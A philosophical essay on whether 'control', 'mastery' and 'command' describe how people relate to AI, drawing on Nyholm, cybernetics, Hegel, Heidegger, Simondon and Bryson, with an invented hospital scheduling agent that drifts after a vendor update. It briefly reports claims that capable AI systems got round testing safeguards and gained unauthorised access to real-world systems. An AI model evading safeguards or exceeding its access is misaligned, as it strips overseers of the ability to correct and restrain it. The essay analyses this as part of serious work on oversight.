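# Control and mastery as descriptions of how humans relate to AI

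## What control, mastery and command mean

Control, mastery and command are common words for how humans relate to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, the computer programs that recommend, write, plan and increasingly act on somebody's behalf. Politicians use these words in declarations, and companies use them in safety policies. Engineers use "control" in a technical sense that is older than AI. Philosophers of technology and ethicists disagree about whether the words accurately describe how people relate to these systems, and about whether people should want such a relation.

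Political speech runs the two disagreements together. In September 2026 leaders and ministers of twenty countries, with the President of the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". "Must" sets a goal, but "remain" implies that AI is already under human control. The signatories also report that capable systems have got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which supports the goal but casts doubt on the description. Two days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the United Nations that "We could lose control of the future to AI", as the Jamaica Gleaner reported in *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). His warning implies that humans have control now, and it concerns control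 of the future, which is much larger than a computer program.

The phrase "loss of control" has since spread into agreements. Six governments and ten companies were among those that signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) in November. The declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, lists "loss of control" among the risks from more autonomous or misaligned models (a misaligned model pursues something other than what people want from it). Later that month Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, denied believing that people should "surrender human free will" to AI. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) separates the question of whether machines should govern people from the question of whether people should let machines do more work and make more decisions independently. Someone can reject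 government by machine and still welcome a lot of delegation, meaning handing over a task while keeping some authority over the result.

Two tests help to sort such statements. Descriptive adequacy is whether the word fits what happens, which here means whether people can make these systems behave as intended and correct them. Normative adequacy is whether the relation is worth wanting. A statement can pass one test and fail the other. A tyrant may really control a country, and control of the weather might be well worth having although nobody has it. If control of AI fails only the descriptive test, the sensible response is to build better controls, but if it fails only the normative test, better controls make things worse. Failing both would be a reason to look for another framing, meaning a way of describing the relation that emphasizes different features and raises different questions.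 The tests are connected in one way, because a goal that nobody could reach is usually a poor goal.

### Control and its five aspects

Controlling something means having the power to make it behave as one intends and to correct it when it does not. This power comes in degrees and has several dimensions. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) begins with directness. A driver who turns the steering wheel controls the car's direction directly, while a passenger who tells a willing chauffeur where to go controls it indirectly. People also control themselves in both ways. Most people can raise an arm by deciding to, but they can change a bad mood only indirectly, if at all, for example by listening to jazz or running in the forest.

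Control can also be more or less robust, depending on the range of circumstances in which it holds. A skilled driver can control a car in the rain and when tired, while a poor driver may need a dry road and a good night's sleep. With AI, the worry is that control that works in the laboratory may fail outside it.

Nyholm then draws five aspects of control from the philosophical literature, without claiming that the list is complete:

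1. Alignment: the thing tracks one's values, wishes or instructions.
2. Understanding: one knows how it works, in more or less detail.
3. Monitoring: one can watch what it is doing.
4. Intervention: one can steer it, with more or less precision, ease and frequency.
5. Change or stopping: one can alter, update or discontinue it.

A person who had all five aspects fully, in every circumstance, would have as much control as anyone could. This is rare, and more often each aspect is partial and different people hold different ones.

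The list doesn't weight its aspects, so it gives a profile rather than a total score. One aspect, alignment, provides little control without others further down the list. If a machine happens to do what someone wants, but that person could neither notice nor correct a deviation, they are lucky, and it would be odd to call this control. The later aspects also depend on others, since a stop button is of limited use to someone who can't tell when to press it.

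### Feedback, and losing control by degrees

The engineering notion of control is simpler. A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target, switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference, and measures again. In 1948, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described control as the use of communication and feedback to regulate a system towards a goal. Control in this sense does not require a mind. An AI agent that keeps a warehouse stocked controls the inventory in the same way that a thermostat controls the temperature. So "the AI is in control" can be a technical statement that the AI is the component that uses feedback to adjust the system.

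Feedback does not establish whether the target was a good one. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on rival ideas of what it means to control technology, recalls Wiener's use of Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a novice enchants a broom to do the cleaning, cannot make it stop, chops it in half and then faces two brooms. The apprentice can see what the broom is doing, but he lacks the fifth item on Nyholm's list. Building a system also does not prove that one controls it. Wiener explained that a machine can learn to beat its designer at a game, although all its powers came from the designer, if the legal moves are knowable, a clear criterion ranks them as better or worse, and the machine can adjust its play to score higher.

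Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that much of the writing on loss of control never establishes what control is. Their own definition makes control the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goal must not be a foregone conclusion. The conditions exclude some tempting cases. Nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery winner did not control the draw, because the win was not reliable. Four things have to be in place:

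- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to replace them when they fail.
- There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system must have enough capacity for the disturbances it will meet, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails here, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year.
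- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole.

Chin and colleagues express control as a function f(g, s) of a goal g and a system s. Its value is "yes" when the goal is plausible and the system can reliably bring it about. Someone is in control of g if some available system s makes f(g, s) = yes. One use of the notation is to show that the value can be "yes" for a goal and "no" for one of its sub-goals. For example, a delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time by setting routes and paying bonuses, without controlling how each driver handles the truck. Chin and colleagues therefore ask of any claim about human control who has the control and at what level.

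Control in this sense can be lost gradually, and AI far below superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) is enough to cause the loss. Klarna and Starbucks in South Korea both lost control this way, though the AI did not gain it in either case. Klarna, a payments company, put an AI assistant on customer service, said that it did the work of 700 agents, and slowed its hiring. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, against a human average of eleven. Then service in unusual cases got much worse, and the company went back to recruiting people. In Chin and colleagues' terms, Klarna had given up requisite variety. At Starbucks in South Korea, a generative AI tool reportedly supplied a slogan for a "tank" tumbler, which the company launched in May 2026 on the anniversary of the Gwangju massacre. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval, but some signed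 without opening the attachments, and the slogan was added later without being submitted for approval.

A definition this wide covers many ordinary failures. Chin and colleagues accept this, and count missed trains and lost elections as losses of control. The signatories in Paris presumably meant only systems that people cannot restrain. Control of an AI system is best kept separate from control of the things people care about, such as a food supply or a hospital's waiting list. Either can be lost without the other, as when a firm loses its customers even though its program follows every instruction.

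Chin and colleagues discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who call control of a complex social system a fantasy, so that there is none to lose. Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can disturb such a system but never instruct it, and they recommend "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit the system's own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that watching how a system works and shaping its conditions is very close to what they themselves mean by control. That seems right about indirect control, and it makes much of the disagreement a matter of framing. But Watson and Brezovec's objection still applies to a manager who expects an organisation to obey like a machine.

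### Influence, mastery and command

Causing something is different from controlling it. Wheeler's *Autonomy* illustrates the difference with an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A footballer takes a free kick in a strong wind, allows for the wind, perhaps even uses it, and scores. The player controlled the kick despite having no control over the wind. The wind affected the ball's path but didn't control it, because wind has no goal and makes no corrections. So a person can control a machine without controlling every cause that acts on it, and people who affect what a machine does may not control it.

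Wheeler adds, again drawing on Dennett, that people can sometimes control a thing that controls itself by arranging circumstances to which it will predictably respond. The delivery company does this when it offers its drivers a bonus. So an AI agent that chooses its own steps is not necessarily out of control; much depends on how predictable its responses are. People also give up control on purpose, as tennis players do when they spin a racquet to decide who serves.

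Mastery can mean skilled command of an instrument or dominion over a subordinate. A violinist's mastery is the first kind, and consists of years of practice, a trained ear and fine movement of the hands. A slaveholder's mastery over an enslaved person is the second kind, which requires power over someone who has wishes of their own and may need no skill. Nyholm uses both cases, admiring control of the violin and condemning control of the person. With AI, too, someone can have skill without dominion, or the reverse. An office clerk may get superb work out of a chatbot but have no power to alter it or switch it off. A director who signed the contract and understands nothing of the product may have the power to end its use but no skill with it. An advertisement for a course on "mastering AI" offers skill, while fears about who will be master in the end concern dominion.

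Command is control exercised by giving orders to something that can interpret them and carry them out. A person can command a chauffeur, for example, but not a violin. Conversational AI has made command a natural word for using a computer, since people now type or speak what they want in ordinary sentences. But giving orders does not guarantee getting what one intends. In the armed forces, "control" can refer to a commander's authority over other organisations, and an officer can hold such authority over a unit that ignores every order. Even when an order is obeyed, the result may be no better. Nyholm takes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy the example of a self-driving car that does whatever its passenger says. Told to stop, it stops in the middle of the highway and causes a crash. The car followed the order exactly, but the passenger, who presumably wanted to get out safely,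 did not have control in any sense worth having.

All of these words also need a subject, someone who is in control. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* points out that "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" is told from the designer's point of view, and pairs it with a story about Jessica, a teenager whose hand-me-down laptop has been secretly recording her through its camera and microphone. The laptop is under human control, but the human in control is not Jessica.

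### A hospital, a manager and a vendor

Control can be divided, as in this invented case. A hospital schedules surgery with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks over many steps without waiting for instructions. The directors bought the agent from a vendor and wrote its priorities: clinical urgency first, then time spent waiting, then full use of the operating theatres. Every afternoon the agent rearranges the schedule for the coming fortnight. A manager gets a list of about sixty changes, each with a one-line reason, and has until six o'clock to veto any of them.

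One night the vendor updates the model remotely. From then on the agent gives more weight to keeping theatres full than the directors intended, and nobody at the hospital or the vendor notices. A week later the agent postpones a patient's gallbladder removal by twelve days to fit in two shorter operations. The reason on the list is "theatre efficiency", and the manager doesn't object. The gallbladder ruptures before the new date, and the patient spends three weeks in intensive care.

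On Nyholm's five aspects, the manager, the hospital (meaning its directors) and the vendor come out like this:

| Aspect | Manager | Hospital | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Partial: most changes are acceptable | Partial: the agent has drifted from the written priorities | Partial: the update runs, with an effect the vendor did not want |
| Understanding | Low: one line per change | Low: knows the priorities, not how the model weighs them | Fair: knows the model, not the patients |
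| Monitoring | Fair: a daily list without clinical notes | Low: monthly totals | Low: usage statistics, no patient records |
| Intervention | High for a single operation, none for the pattern | Fair: can rewrite the priorities | High for the pattern, none for a single operation |
| Change or stopping | None | High on paper, very costly in practice | High: can update or withdraw the model |

The columns do not add up to one competent controller. The manager could have saved the patient by vetoing the change, but had no way of knowing that it was the one to veto. The vendor's engineers could have found the fault in the update, but they never saw its effect on the ward. The directors can switch the agent off, but because they closed the old scheduling office, operations would then halt for days. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a person may approve a decision without being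 able to evaluate it, and that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down without having an acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. On that account, control belongs to the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machines, and putting a human in the chain of decisions does not establish it. In feedback terms, the hospital can sense, decide and intervene, but what one party senses does not reach the party that could intervene.

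How well "control" describes the case depends on who is said to have it. The manager controls the agent when it makes any single booking, but not in how it builds the schedule as a whole. It was fair to say that the hospital controlled the agent before the update, but this became a poor description afterward. Humans in general may have controlled the agent throughout, but that would not have helped the patient.

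The normative test is harder, because giving the manager more control is not obviously desirable. To evaluate sixty changes properly, the manager would have to read sixty sets of notes each afternoon, which would leave the hospital little reason to have replaced its scheduling office. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that limits on what a system may do, automated monitoring and rehearsed responses can replace approval of every action, provided that they preserve the ability to step in when conditions change. The hospital could, for instance, bar the agent from postponing any patient above a set level of urgency without a surgeon's signature. The manager would then have fewer decisions to make, and doctors would review the operations that most need their judgement.

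## Mastery, and the argument that it defeats itself

The hospital's directors wanted a schedule without the work of drawing one up. Philosophers have written about such wishes since antiquity, when rich households used slaves to fulfil them. Some concluded that mastery is bad for the master, or even that it defeats itself, and in 2015 the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh extended the argument to automation. The argument is about mastery as dominion over a subordinate, but mastery as skill also matters.

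### Living tools and masters of nature

In *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle describes a slave as a living instrument and a possession who belongs wholly to the master. He illustrates the difference between living and lifeless instruments with a ship's pilot, who uses both a look-out man and a rudder. He then imagines tools that work by themselves, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". If shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre unguided, he argues, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves. Companies that sell AI agents now promise something very similar, tools that anticipate what their users want as well as follow instructions.

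Aristotle's belief that some people were slaves by nature and benefited from slavery is indefensible, but his account of what a master has to know does not depend on it. The master need only know how to order the work that the slave must know how to do, and Aristotle calls this no great science. Masters who can afford a steward leave even the ordering to him and spend their time on philosophy or politics. Such a master has dominion but almost no skill, and Aristotle does not see that as a weakness.

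In the sixth part of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes hoped for a practical philosophy that would let people understand how fire, water, air and the stars act as clearly as they understood the crafts of their artisans. People could then make themselves "as it were, the masters and possessors of nature". He wanted labour-saving devices and, above all, better medicine, perhaps even a remedy for the infirmities of old age.

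Descartes thought mastery of nature comes from understanding it. Someone who describes a task to an AI agent in two sentences, with little idea of how the agent works, is closer to Aristotle's master. Descartes also admitted that he could not carry out all the necessary experiments himself. He thought paid craftsmen would be the most useful helpers because they would do exactly as he told them, so even his mastery of nature involved command over people.

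### Hegel's lord and bondsman

The best-known argument that mastery defeats itself appears in a few dense pages of *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807), by the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel. English speakers usually call it the master–slave dialectic, though "lord and bondsman" is closer to the German. Jean-Jacques Rousseau had already written that whoever believes himself the master of others is more of a slave than they are. Hegel tries to show why by starting from the master's own aims and arguing that mastery cannot achieve them, a method philosophers call immanent critique. His argument therefore doesn't depend on a moral rule that the master could reject.

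Hegel starts from the claim that people are fully self-conscious only when somebody else acknowledges, or "recognises", them. A person may feel sure of being free and independent, but this is only a private conviction until another free being confirms it. The recognition has to be mutual. Two people who have not yet learned this each try to be recognised without recognising the other, and they fight. Each risks his life to prove that he is more than a creature attached to staying alive. If one kills the other, the winner still lacks recognition, because the dead cannot give it.

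The fight can also end with one of them submitting to stay alive. The winner becomes the lord, and the loser becomes the bondsman, who works on things for the lord to enjoy. At first the lord seems to have everything, since the bondsman acknowledges him and does the work for him.

But the lord wanted an independent being to confirm his freedom, and he has made the bondsman dependent. Hegel calls the resulting recognition "one-sided and unequal". The lord also needs the bondsman's labour for everything he consumes, and his enjoyment does not last. The bondsman has to hold back his desire to consume the thing in front of him and learn to shape it instead. What he makes lasts, and in it he discovers that he has a "mind of his own". So the bondsman gains skill and a kind of independence through work, while the lord, who does no work, gains neither.

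Saunders (2025), in *What's Wrong with the Master?*, says this argument proves less than its reputation suggests. He begins by examining the word "depends". Someone who throws litter into a neighbour's garden every day depends on the neighbour having a garden, but nobody would call this a weakness. A lord depends on having a bondsman in the same trivial sense. He depends more seriously on the bondsman's labour, though Saunders wonders how seriously if the lord could do the work himself and merely prefers not to.

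The argument also depends on what the master wants. Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist and critic of colonialism whom Saunders quotes, described a master who laughs at the slave's consciousness and wants work from him, not recognition. Hegel's argument gives this master no reason to be disappointed. A master who does want recognition may be able to get it from other masters, much as members of privileged castes have long got it from one another while scorning those below them. The philosopher Robert Brandom compares the master to a celebrity who depends on fans but despises them. Saunders replies that the celebrity could find another celebrity, and they could scorn the fans together.

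Saunders concludes that mastery defeats itself only for a master who wants complete independence, or who wants an equal's recognition from the person he dominates. He thinks the real wrong in mastery is dominating somebody, whether or not it makes the master happy. With AI, this moral objection needs a victim, who might be the machine, if it can be wronged, or other people the master uses it to dominate. The point about what masters want applies to AI without needing a victim, since the hospital, like Fanon's master, wanted work.

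### The tragedy of the master

In "The tragedy of the master", Mark Coeckelbergh responds to warnings that robots and AI will enslave humans. He argues that the main problem with automation is that people remain masters. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The lord in Hegel's story has somebody else do the work, and so loses direct contact with the things he uses.
2. Automation puts people in the lord's place, because the machine does the work and comes between them and nature.
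3. People then depend on the machine, which makes them vulnerable.
4. They no longer work on things themselves, which makes them alienated, with less practical know-how and a more distant experience of the world.
5. The masters themselves become automated.

If this is right, automation can harm people even when every machine does exactly what they tell it to. Making machines more obedient would not help, and might lead people to hand more over to them.

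The obvious objection to the analogy is that a machine gives no recognition, whereas Hegel's lord and bondsman are both self-conscious and fought over recognition in the first place. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic* answers this objection by drawing on Don Ihde, a philosopher who studied how people relate to technology, to argue that a technological object can play the part of Hegel's "other". For example, soldiers give robots names, protect them and even risk their lives to save them.

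These soldiers show that people can treat a machine as an other, but not that the machine gives anything back, and Hegel insists that action from one side only is useless. The soldier's position is the reverse of the lord's, since the lord receives recognition without returning it. A chatbot that praises its user's essay may seem closer to the bondsman, but a company trained it to please, so its praise, like a courtier's, has little value as recognition.

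The bondsman's side does not transfer well to machines either. He gains a mind of his own only because he has feared for his whole existence, served under discipline and shaped things by his labour. A machine that gets better with use has, at most, done the labour, and Hegel writes that without the fear the result is only stubbornness, or cleverness within a limited range.

Still, none of Coeckelbergh's three harms requires recognition. Fanon's master is a better model than Hegel's for somebody who owns a machine, and Fanon's master also depends on others' work. This leaves a simpler argument about what happens to people when they stop doing things for themselves. It draws less on Hegel than the title suggests, and it is easier to test.

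#### Dependence and vulnerability

Dependence is not always a harm. People who live in cities depend on waterworks they could not run, and most are better off for it. Saunders's doubt about the lord raises the question of what would happen if the machine stopped tomorrow. The hospital would be in trouble, but it could use the same agent and be much less vulnerable if it had kept a small office that drew up the schedule by hand one week in ten. The office would cost money, and a director under pressure to save might well cut it. The third premise therefore holds for people who have kept no other way of getting the work done.

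#### Whether supervising is work

Coeckelbergh anticipates the objection that masters still have work to do, since somebody must keep the automation running. He replies that work means mixing one's labour with nature. An operator who only monitors and supervises does not do that, but someone who repairs the machine does. The repairer is less alienated and has know-how, a different kind of knowledge.

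Coeckelbergh also allows for degrees of delegation. A surgeon who operates on a distant patient through a robot still performs much of the action. A remotely operated robot on another planet may even bring people closer to a part of nature they could not otherwise touch. But he adds that the operators may still feel some alienation and that they depend heavily on the technology.

The distinction between monitoring and repairing is useful, but the definition of work behind it, as mixing labour with nature, is too narrow. Judges and translators hardly do this, and it would be strange to conclude that they do not work. AI takes over a great deal of desk work like theirs, and automating it could take away little contact with nature because it involved hardly any.

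Hegel's description of labour fits these cases better. The bondsman learns because the thing he works on resists him and he has to find out how to shape it. A programmer hunting for a fault meets resistance, and so does an editor who checks a draft against its sources and rewrites half of it. The hospital manager, who skims one-line reasons, meets hardly any. So supervision can be labour in Hegel's sense if the supervisor has to find out what has gone wrong and fix it.

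Losing that work can also mean losing control. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that people who only watch an automated process lose the skill they need when it fails. Mastery as dominion can therefore weaken mastery as skill, and without that skill people may be unable to tell whether the machine has carried out their orders well.

Aristotle's master avoided this difficulty at least with his dinner, because people can judge a meal by tasting it, even if they can't cook. Few patients can judge a diagnosis without knowing some medicine. Mastery is most likely to undermine itself in tasks like diagnosis, where judging the result takes much the same knowledge as producing it. This claim is narrower than Coeckelbergh's, but people can check it one task at a time.

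#### Automated masters

It is less clear what it would mean for a master to become automated. It could mean that people fall into the machine's routine, as the hospital manager does by approving changes every afternoon at the agent's pace and in its categories. Factory workers have long complained of this. It could also mean that people let someone or something else give the orders, as Aristotle's rich householders did when they hired stewards, and as a company does when it sets one AI agent to assign tasks to others. The company may still be able to stop the whole system, but it no longer commands the individual agents in any ordinary sense.

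Neither result is inevitable. A firm can automate its invoices without letting the software set the pace of anyone's work, and its own staff can still assign tasks. The fifth premise therefore describes a risk of delegating a great deal and gives little reason to avoid machines in general.

#### Coeckelbergh's doubts about masters and slaves

After constructing this argument, Coeckelbergh questions it, along with the habit of thinking in terms of masters and slaves, because he objects to what that habit assumes about people and technology. His example of the surgeon suggests one reason. The surgeon's robot is part of how the surgeon reaches the patient, rather than a servant or a rival. People who fear a robot uprising still think in terms of masters and slaves, but with robots as the masters. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson keeps humans as the masters when she proposes that robots should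 be slaves.

Coeckelbergh does find some use for talk of masters and slaves, because it draws attention to relations between humans, including who gains power through automation and who loses a job. This seems a better use for it than describing machines, because people who lose their jobs to a machine can be subordinate to somebody, and nobody has shown that the machine is subordinate in the same way.

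### Heidegger on the wish to master technology

Coeckelbergh asks how mastery affects the master. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger asks where the wish to master technology comes from. He grants that the usual view of technology as a means to human ends is correct but incomplete. On that view, everything depends on handling technology properly, so people set out to master it. Heidegger observes that this wish becomes more urgent "the more technology threatens to slip from human control". The 2026 call for control of frontier AI fits his description well.

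Heidegger thinks technology is both a means and a way in which things show up for people, which he calls a "revealing". An old windmill turns when the wind blows, and stores nothing. A hydroelectric plant on the Rhine makes the river a source of water pressure, on call for turbines that are themselves on call for the electricity network. He calls anything that shows up this way "standing-reserve", meaning stock that is ready to be ordered.

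Heidegger calls the whole outlook "Enframing". Nobody chose it, and nobody can simply swap it for another, as they could with a framing in the ordinary sense. It also extends to people, and his examples are talk of "human resources" and of the supply of patients for a clinic. He writes that people pose as "lord of the earth" just when they are about to become stock themselves.

His case against mastery follows from this. Regulating and securing things are the chief characteristics of the modern technological outlook. Mastering technology means regulating and securing it, so the wish for mastery is part of the outlook that causes the trouble.

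The hospital example shows the persuasive part of the argument. Better control would have restored the weight that the directors meant to give to full operating theatres, but even perfect control would not have led anybody to ask whether a hospital should think of patients as a way to fill theatres.

But a wish that comes from a bad outlook can still be right. A landlord who thinks of a house only as an asset should still put out a fire in the kitchen. Heidegger also describes the outlook so broadly that almost any organised effort could be an example of it, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence against him.

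Heidegger rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and rebelling helplessly against it, which he says amount to the same thing. He wants people to reach a "free relationship" with technology by questioning what it is. Thomson updates this advice in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025). He argues that people can recognise what alarming technological developments give them to think about only if they step back, at least briefly, from the demand to immediately stop or control the technologies. A hospital that followed this advice might ask what it wants surgery to be like before buying an AI agent, and might decide to leave some operating theatre time empty.

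### Simondon's conductor

The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon argues in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) that culture has become a defence against technology because people misunderstand machines and assume that they contain no human reality. In his view, somebody who understands a machine finds other people's gestures and inventions in it. *Introduction to Simondon* explains that a culture without this understanding treats technology either as a set of neutral instruments that serve technocrats or as a monstrous double of humanity. On this account, the ideas of the obedient slave and the rebellious robot come from the same ignorance.

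Simondon wants humans to relate to machines as a conductor relates to an orchestra, not as a supervisor relates to a group of slaves. A person in this role works among the machines, adjusting how they fit together, inventing new arrangements, and explaining them to people who do not understand them. The role requires what Simondon calls open machines, which people can repair, alter and use in new combinations. A closed machine is a black box, whose users know its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between.

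Simondon thinks workers, engineers and owners in modern industry are all alienated from machines because they deal with machines only for their economic value. His remedy is to know machines better, which might also help with the loss of know-how that worries Coeckelbergh.

A conductor knows the score, hears a wrong note, and can stop the players and start again. These abilities cover at least understanding, monitoring and intervention, three of the five aspects of control that Nyholm lists. So Simondon rejects mastery as dominion but keeps mastery as skill. Conducting a rehearsal is also more like repairing than monitoring, because the conductor has to find out why a passage sounds wrong and get the players to change it.

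A follower of Simondon would want the staff to be able to inspect and adjust the priorities of the hospital's agent, and would not let the vendor update it without a trial on the hospital's own cases. The hospital would also employ a technician who knew both the model and the wards, and who might well have noticed the drift towards full operating theatres before it harmed the patient.

This would be harder to do with a large AI model than with the machines of 1958. A mechanic can take an engine apart and see what each piece does, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that even its developers understand only in part. The comparison with an orchestra may also be too reassuring, because musicians usually want the concert to go well, and the worst they can do by ignoring the conductor is ruin it.

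### The danger of leaving machines ungoverned

The reply to both philosophers is that giving up the wish for mastery would leave dangerous machines ungoverned. An AI system that can get round its safeguards could do harm before people work out a better relationship with technology. If cautious people stop trying to control such systems, either nobody will govern them or less cautious people will. Somebody has to be able to stop a machine that is doing harm, wherever the wish to stop it comes from.

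This is a strong reply to anyone who would give up control together with dominion. Simondon does not propose that, since a conductor who could not stop the orchestra would be of little use. Heidegger is more vulnerable to it, because he recommends a way of thinking and gives no procedure for dealing with a machine that is causing damage now. The pause Thomson recommends may be brief, but even a brief pause carries a risk that depends on what the machine can do in the meantime.

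The reply is weaker if it assumes that anyone who wants control wants to be a master. A bomb disposal officer wants as much control over a bomb as possible to prevent harm, with no desire for mastery or recognition. People can want control of AI for the same reason, and Hegel's argument then gives them no reason to stop. Coeckelbergh's worry about lost know-how still applies to them, because an officer who leaves every bomb to a robot may not remember how to defuse one when the robot breaks down.

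## The case for treating AI as a tool under command

Like the bomb disposal officer, most people who defend command over AI want the machine to do its job and a person to answer for any harm it does. They are not interested in the machine's recognition. They argue for command from ownership and from safety, and the two arguments support rather different kinds of command.

### The argument from ownership

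Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, gives the best-known version of the ownership argument. She counts as a robot anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, including a digital assistant that only listens and talks. She asks which metaphor for such things is correct, and she means two things by "correct": accurate about what people are making, and appropriate as a guide to what they should make and how they should sell it. These come close to the descriptive and normative tests. Her answer is that robots should be "servants you own", which she distinguishes from people you own. Her reasoning comes to this:

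1. People design, make, own and operate robots. They also determine the robots' goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn.
2. When a tool does damage, the operator is normally at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made.
3. A robot is a tool in this respect, however much sensing and decision-making its makers put into it.
4. Treating robots as persons or peers leads people to spend care on them that would do more good elsewhere, and gives makers and operators something else to blame.
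5. So people should build, sell and legally classify robots as servants that somebody owns.

The worry about misplaced care rests on people's limited time and attention for social relationships. Bryson wants nobody to hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a burning building. She says builders have a duty to ensure this by backing up a robot's memory elsewhere and giving it a mass-produced body, so that its owner can always replace it.

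Bryson's example of a company escaping blame is an unstaffed railway station. The ticket machines may offer more languages than a rural clerk could, but when a train skips its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. The company's responsibility has shrunk from what a reasonable employee could do to what a machine can do, and the company decides how much to spend on the machine. Bryson sees the same danger in military robots. She compares blaming a robot to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq where guards abused prisoners, while excusing the chain of command that created the conditions there.

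The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which conflates two claims. Robots would not exist without human decisions, which is a good reason to hold humans responsible for them, but it does not follow that humans determine what robots do. The vendor in the hospital example determined the scheduling agent's goals indirectly, by updating the model, and the agent ended up with a preference for full operating theatres that the vendor never wanted. Similarly, a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite they did not choose. Bryson's premise therefore works better as a claim about who should be liable than as a description of who is in control.

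The second premise also has a problem, because makers can escape blame by calling their product a tool. If the operator is normally at fault, the obvious person to blame for the ruptured gallbladder is the hospital manager, who failed to veto the change. Bryson would let the operator sue over a manufacturing fault, but the vendor would presumably reply that the update worked as designed and that the hospital should have checked the list. Avoiding the word "partner" does not settle how to divide the blame between a system's makers and its users.

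Ober and Tasioulas (2024) reach a similar view by a different argument in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*. They want people to treat AI systems as "intelligent tools" that help humans exercise their own capacities. On their account, people first decide, through moral reasoning with one another, which ends are worth pursuing and by what means, and only then use the tool. The AI systems they describe can pursue a goal but cannot question whether it is worth pursuing, and it is acceptable to use them as tools because of that incapacity, not because someone owns them.

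This makes the tool view conditional. Ober and Tasioulas hold that people should not try to build a machine with human-level reason, and that if they did, they could not morally use it as a tool, even if they still had the power to. Bryson's argument has a similar condition. She expects people to own whatever they manufacture, so she wants them not to manufacture anything they would owe duties to. Both defences of command therefore hold only if builders refrain from making such machines. Ober and Tasioulas observe that the industry's main objective is to reproduce the full range of human intellectual abilities.

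They draw a warning from Aristotle here. He defended slavery by supposing that some people could follow reasoning without being able to deliberate for themselves, but he admitted that observers could not tell these people from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas think he persisted because his ideal city needed the labour. Companies that profit from an AI system would have a similar motive to go on calling it a tool after the description had stopped being true. (Whether servitude could wrong a machine is a separate question.)

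In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) defends the tool view against the historian Yuval Harari's claim in an interview that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that people who see AI as a competitor take agency away from humans and give it to machines, or more accurately to whoever designs and controls the machines. People who see it as a collaborator, she argues, forget that collaboration requires parties of similar status, capable of intention and moral responsibility. She reserves "agent" for something that acts with forethought and intention and can regulate and reflect on its own conduct.

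That demanding definition suits the question of blame, because it makes little sense to blame something that cannot reflect. It is much less useful for judging whether a system will do what people tell it to, since even an animal with no moral responsibility, such as a horse, can disobey its rider.

### The word "slave"

The word "slaves" in Bryson's title kept many readers from considering her argument. Glass Bead's *Machines and the Ethics of Miscegenation* describes how slavery reduced black people to the status of objects, denied them souls and intelligence, and placed them somewhere between beast and automaton. In effect, slaveholders had applied Aristotle's phrase about living tools to human beings. Given that history, calling a machine a slave can sound like a revival of the old classification. The word also works against Bryson's own thesis, because Roman law treated a slave as property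 but also, for some purposes, as a person. "Slave" therefore suggests the in-between status that she wants to deny to robots.

Bryson has largely conceded the point about the word. In her blog post *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she explains that she had assumed everyone agreed humans cannot be slaves, and had thought the line would emphasise how unlike humans robots are. She came to realise that nobody can use the term without invoking its human history, and dropped the line from her talks. In a 2021 update, she added that the metaphor might now seem insane, though electrical engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for components.

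In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson restates the argument without the metaphor. People make both their machines and their ethical systems, she argues, so they decide AI's place in society rather than discover it, and they are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to". The 2010 chapter had already offered an alternative for readers who disliked the idea of servants. If a robot's only goals come from its owner, the owner can regard it as an extension of their own mind, which is close to how Coeckelbergh sees the surgeon's robot.

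### The argument from safety

Ownership matters little to the other argument, which would apply to a machine that nobody owned. It goes back to Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener was attacking the common belief that a machine can only do what people put into it and must therefore always remain open to their interference. His evidence was machines that learn to beat their designers, which programs for checkers (draughts) could already do after ten to twenty hours of play and training. His argument runs roughly as follows:

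1. A machine that learns can find ways to its goal that its makers did not foresee.
2. The goal that people give it may differ from what they really want.
3. It can act faster than they can work out what it is doing.
4. So unless they are sure of the goal, they need to keep the power to stop the machine, and enough information to know when to use it.

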